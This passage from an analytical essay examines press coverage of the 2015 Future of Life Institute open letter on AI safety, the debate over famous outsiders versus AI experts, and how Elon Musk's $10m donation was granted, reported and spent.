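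Hawking and Musk also had a real connection to the letter. Both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as The Register pointed out, and Musk had invested in Vicarious, an AI company whose two founders were among the first ten names on the list. Leading with them was ordinary news judgement, since few readers would have recognised Dietterich's name and many would have stopped to read about Hawking.

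The drawback was that outlets repeated old quotations along with the names. ITPro's article on the letter reported Musk's MIT remarks at length, including those on regulation, although the letter did not ask for regulation. The Register also repeated the two men's warnings, but it prevented confusion by saying that the letter was "considerably more upbeat" than they were.

### Did famous outsiders stand in for the experts?

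Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has made the most developed argument about this. The 2019 article on prestigious commentators calls them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who make public claims about another. Galanos argues that a series of them presented AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018 and shaped how the press and governments saw it, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

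Galanos begins with theories of what makes someone an expert, then assembles a chronology of public statements and press reports and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. A chronology is good evidence of who spoke and when, but weaker evidence of influence. Officials who began writing about the risks of AI after Hawking's interview may have been reacting to Hawking, to the rapid progress in AI that had worried him, or both.

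Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), adds interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. Galanos concludes that influential people with no technical specialisation were responsible for a trend of presenting AI as either a utopian solution or a nightmare that would end humanity. But the interviews make it harder to blame only outsiders. Specialists complained that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear too much, and many also admitted that they often exaggerated their promises slightly to win funding. They also disagreed about what AI is, which makes it difficult to say exactly who counts as an expert in it.

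The coverage of January 2015 fits the first half of Galanos's argument well. A physicist and an entrepreneur came first almost everywhere.

The second half, the absence of experts, fits badly because the letter's signatories included the presidents of two major AI organisations, the founders of DeepMind and the leading figures in deep learning. Russell had also co-written the 2014 article. *Diary of a Doomer*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, answers the claim that none of the early worriers were AI experts by noting that Russell co-wrote the field's main textbook. Experts were taking part in January 2015, and their apparent absence was mostly due to news reports leaving them out.

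That reply also has a limit, because by signing the letter AI researchers agreed that safety research was worth doing but did not endorse Hawking's view that AI could end the human race. Walsh, for example, signed it but told readers of The Conversation that climate change and the financial crisis were more imminent dangers. A headline describing him as a supporter of Hawking's warning would have been wrong.

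The participants thought the press exaggerated their differences. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, describes an American radio discussion that April in which all three guests emphasized how much AI researchers agreed about safety. Commentators had sometimes contrasted Horvitz with Bill Gates, who was worried about superintelligence, but Horvitz said that the two were close and that reports of their disagreement were overblown. Galef was writing for FLI, which had an interest in showing a united field, but the names on the letter support at least the limited claim that researchers with different fears wanted the same research.

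### Who speaks about AI in later coverage

Later research found that a different group, industry, was most prominent in AI coverage. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones to sex robots.

Industry also supplied a third of the sources, though summaries of the study differ on whether that means a third of articles or a third of individual sources. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* reports that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33 per cent of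 unique sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The second version is more likely to be right, since Brennen and colleagues write that "a plurality of sources" came from industry. Both figures describe coverage some three years after the letter, when companies had many more AI products to announce, so neither can be applied to January 2015.

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied eight newspapers, including the Guardian, in four countries between November 2020 and November 2022. Trained coders read the articles, kept the 1,588 that offered some interpretation of AI, and recorded who gave each interpretation. Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, people from business 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent.

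The researchers also used software to analyse the same newspapers, and politicians came first, at 32.8 per cent. The software counted people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were giving a view on AI, and it mostly missed journalists because they seldom name themselves in their own articles. The human coders' figures are therefore a better guide to who gets to interpret AI for readers.

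On those figures, scientists had nearly as large a voice as business, but Zai and colleagues could not determine which disciplines the scientists came from. Under their categories, Hawking and Russell would both count as scientists, while Musk and the founders of DeepMind would count as business sources.

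## What did Musk's $10m pay for, and how was it reported?

### The announcement

FLI announced Elon Musk's gift on 15 January 2015, four days after it published the open letter. Siegel (2015) relayed the announcement on the robotics site Robohub in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Musk said he donated because "leading AI researchers" were "saying that AI safety is important" and he agreed.

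The letter was probably not Musk's only reason for donating. He had spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion at the Puerto Rico conference, and FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the donation as one of that meeting's three big results, alongside the letter and the research priorities document. He had also endorsed Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

FLI was to run the programme as an open competition. According to CSER (2015), most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to work involving fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), states that the aim was to support the research that the letter's signatories had asked for. In an email to possible applicants, FLI said it would prioritise research that would help keep AI beneficial even if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. Near-term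 projects could also get priority if they were likely to be first steps towards long-term solutions.

### The July 2015 awards

About 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100m, and FLI (2015) invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July it named 37 winning teams and planned to give them about $7m over up to three years. In FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) credits the money to Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker.

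Musk's share of this round was capped at $6m. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought the best proposals would cost more than Musk's share. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped them read the applications.

FLI had to spend Musk's $6m evenly, at $2m a year for three years. A one-year project costing $100,000 would therefore leave $100,000 unallocated in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's extra money had no such condition, so it could pay for shorter projects. Its staff also helped applicants spread their budgets over three years, and in a later update Open Philanthropy estimated that about ten projects would otherwise have lost some value.

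The projects covered nearly every part of the research priorities document. The amounts below come from FLI's annual report, and the descriptions come mostly from the project summaries in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The projects are matched to the document's headings approximately, since many fit under more than one.

| Project leader | Subject | Amount | Part of the document |
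|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The transition to an AI economy | $76,318 | Economics |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Liability for harm caused by autonomous systems | $116,974 | Law |
| Heather Roff, University of Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 | Weapons |
| Alex Aiken, Stanford | Formal proofs that AI software is correct | $100,813 | Verification |
| Long Ouyang, Theiss Research | Software that works out what its user meant | $99,750 | Validity |
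| Benjamin Rubinstein, University of Melbourne | Security of machine-learning systems | $98,532 | Security |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Systems that do what a human overseer would have done | $50,000 | Control |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 | Long-term: aligning values |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Systems that do not resist correction, among other problems | $250,000 | Long-term: corrigibility |
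| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Software that reasons about changes to itself | $36,750 | Long-term: verifying self-modifying systems |

Ouyang's project dealt with a kind of mistake that most press reports on the letter had missed, in which a machine errs by doing exactly what it was told. His example was a program that is asked for a word starting with the letter "a" and returns just "a", which is literally correct but useless. Ouyang proposed to borrow from linguistic research on how listeners infer what a speaker intends from what the speaker chooses to say.

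Tom Dietterich received $200,000 to work on the other half of the validity problem, in which the designer's assumptions about the world are false. He wanted systems to detect situations nobody had planned for, act cautiously and ask a person for help. Bart Selman received $24,950 for a project on what computational complexity implies for scaling up AI. He had told Popular Science that more computing power would not necessarily produce a sudden leap in ability.

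By far the largest grant, $1.5m, went to a joint centre for Bostrom's institute at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) gives the sum as £1m. The university said the grant would make Bostrom's institute the world's largest for studying how technology and policy should respond if AI eventually becomes smarter than people.

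The three largest grants went to members of FLI's scientific advisory board: Bostrom, Russell and Francesca Rossi, who received $275,000 for work on ethical constraints in collective decisions. These grants made up nearly a third of the listed money. This was a potential conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants were concerned about who sat on the review panel. But the field was tiny, and FLI had recruited many of its leading figures as advisers. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting and thought it had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or established safety researchers. They had reason to look closely because Open Philanthropy's money was at stake, but they were also defending their own decision to contribute.

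Open Philanthropy had complaints about the process. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants wondered whether such small sums justified the paperwork. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy did not learn why, but suspected that the pressure to keep budgets small had contributed. It thought this pressure might also partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because deep learning became the basis of the most capable AI systems.

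### How much of the $10m was spent?

FLI's figures for the first round differ. The annual report's headline figure is $7.1m, but the 37 grants it lists add up to $6.70m, and FLI's current page on the programme gives $6.5m. The highest figure is close to the sum of Musk's $6m and Open Philanthropy's contribution, so it may be the money available rather than the money awarded. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's share leaves between $5.3m and $6m from Musk.

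The July 2015 press release said that FLI would keep the remaining $4m of Musk's money for whichever areas proved most promising. Three years later, FLI awarded half of that. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced ten grants for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad, flexible abilities of a person. The two largest, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for research on governing AI and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Conn states that this round and the earlier one were both part of the original $10m.

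FLI therefore awarded between about $7.3m and $8m of Musk's pledge. It evidently paid most of this, since its annual reports describe first instalments in 2015 and second instalments in 2017, and its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) says some first-round projects were still receiving money. It is unclear what happened to the remaining $2m or so.

FLI's tax filings, which ProPublica publishes, do not settle the matter, because they give total contributions for each year without naming donors. They also leave out some of the spending. FLI reported spending $2.9m in 2015, but its tax return for that year shows expenses of only $1.7m, probably because FLI made its grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The host charity of such a fund holds the money and pays the grants that its adviser recommends, so the payments need not pass through the adviser's own accounts.

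FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna credited the first round of grants with more than 40 papers by July 2018. FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 33 for 2017 alone. These totals are evidence that the teams produced research, but they don't show whether it made anyone safer. Open Philanthropy had warned at the outset that the research might contribute nothing useful, and said it did not expect to be able to judge this with confidence.

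### Killer robots and a grants programme

Several outlets treated the gift as a joke. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015) opens with an "unstoppable, vengeful robot" kicking somebody's head across a room. Consumerist's *Elon Musk Donates $10M To Help Save Humankind From The Robots* (2015) describes smart refrigerators turning on their owners. The technology site Engadget wrote that Musk wanted to keep AI "from going full Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Musk had encouraged this tone by joking in the tweet announcing his gift that AI safety was "all fun & games until someone loses an I".

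These writers joked, but they also explained what the money was for. Jalopnik's reporter admitted that the plan was "more nuanced and less fun" than arming the population against robots, described the open grants programme and quoted a long passage from FLI's announcement. The reporter's one mistake was to give 22 January as the deadline for applications, which were due to open that day. Consumerist got the date right and made clear that anybody could apply.

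The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) has fewer jokes and less about the programme. It says only that Musk's money would go to "like-minded researchers around the world", and mentions no competition and no subject other than superintelligence. Much of the article is about Bostrom's book, including his warning that a superintelligence told to make people happy might implant electrodes in their brains. It does say that FLI was not trying to halt AI research. FLI apparently didn't object to the article, since Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, included the newspaper in a sample of the coverage.

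The Guardian also reported the donation, but this account does not use the text of its article, and no other publication discussed here describes the article.

By July, reporters had actual projects to describe. Vanian's (2015) Fortune article, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, began with the fears of Hawking, Gates and Musk but described the disasters in question as "more practical in nature" than Hollywood's. Its examples were who gets the ticket if a robot runs a red light, and whether the owner of trading software that makes its profits illegally can find out by asking it to explain its trades. Vanian also interviewed Daniel Dewey, by then the FLI officer overseeing the grants, who compared safety researchers to the engineer at a nuclear plant who stops the reactor from blowing up while colleagues make it more efficient.

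Vanian's account is the clearest of these reports, but it makes the programme sound more down-to-earth than it was. At least $2.2m, about a third of the first round, went to projects whose leaders said they were studying AI that surpasses humans. Most of that was the grant to Oxford and Cambridge.

Other July reports had a similar tone to January's. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news story on the Oxford Martin School's website, lists the grants soberly under a cartoonish headline. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) repeated the Skynet reference but described several of the projects accurately. FLI had mentioned *Terminator* in its own press release, which came out in the same week as a new film in the series. In the release, Max Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was not that it would happen but "that it distracts from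 the real issues posed by future AI".

### Did the gift change how the letter looked?

Popular Science had just published an essay attacking journalists for reading superintelligence into a harmless letter. On the day Musk's donation was announced, the writer added an update conceding that he had either "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence" or underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is".

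The first explanation concerns FLI's aims and the second only its donor. The update quotes Musk's video announcement, in which he said that "you can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur". Nothing in the letter resembles that remark. In the written announcement, Musk had simply agreed with the researchers. Reporters could choose either statement, and the essay's author predicted that they would choose the "bombshell".

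The first explanation has better support than the essay's author could have known. FLI's leaders evidently wanted to go further than the letter did. Their instructions to applicants favoured work that would still matter for far more capable AI, a third of the money went to projects openly about such systems, and the entire second round was about AGI. In the 2017 report, Tegmark wrote that the open letter "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial. He preferred the principles that FLI drew up at its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, because they explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk.

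The gift also affected how reporters understood the letter's terms. Engadget's January story explained that by "beneficial" Musk meant making sure that computers would "actually listen to us when they surpass our intelligence". The signatories had used the word to cover everything from wages to road deaths. Consumerist also paraphrased Musk's statement as a promise to save its readers from extinction. Consumerist and Jalopnik both quoted FLI's description of itself as "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", a phrase that does not appear in the letter.

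The gift strengthened an existing impression that the letter was a warning about superintelligence. CNET and the BBC had published their alarming reports before anyone outside FLI's circle knew about the money. Measuring the gift's effect would require a systematic comparison of articles from before and after 15 January, rather than a handful of headlines.

### Musk and FLI since then

Musk continued to support FLI's campaigns, signing its 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and its March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But he is no longer central to its finances. FLI's *Finances* describes his gift as seed funding and names the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a major donation in 2021, as its largest donor "by far". FLI spent $46.2m in 2025, more than four times Musk's original pledge. It refuses donations from all companies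 trying to build AGI, including Musk's own, SpaceXAI.
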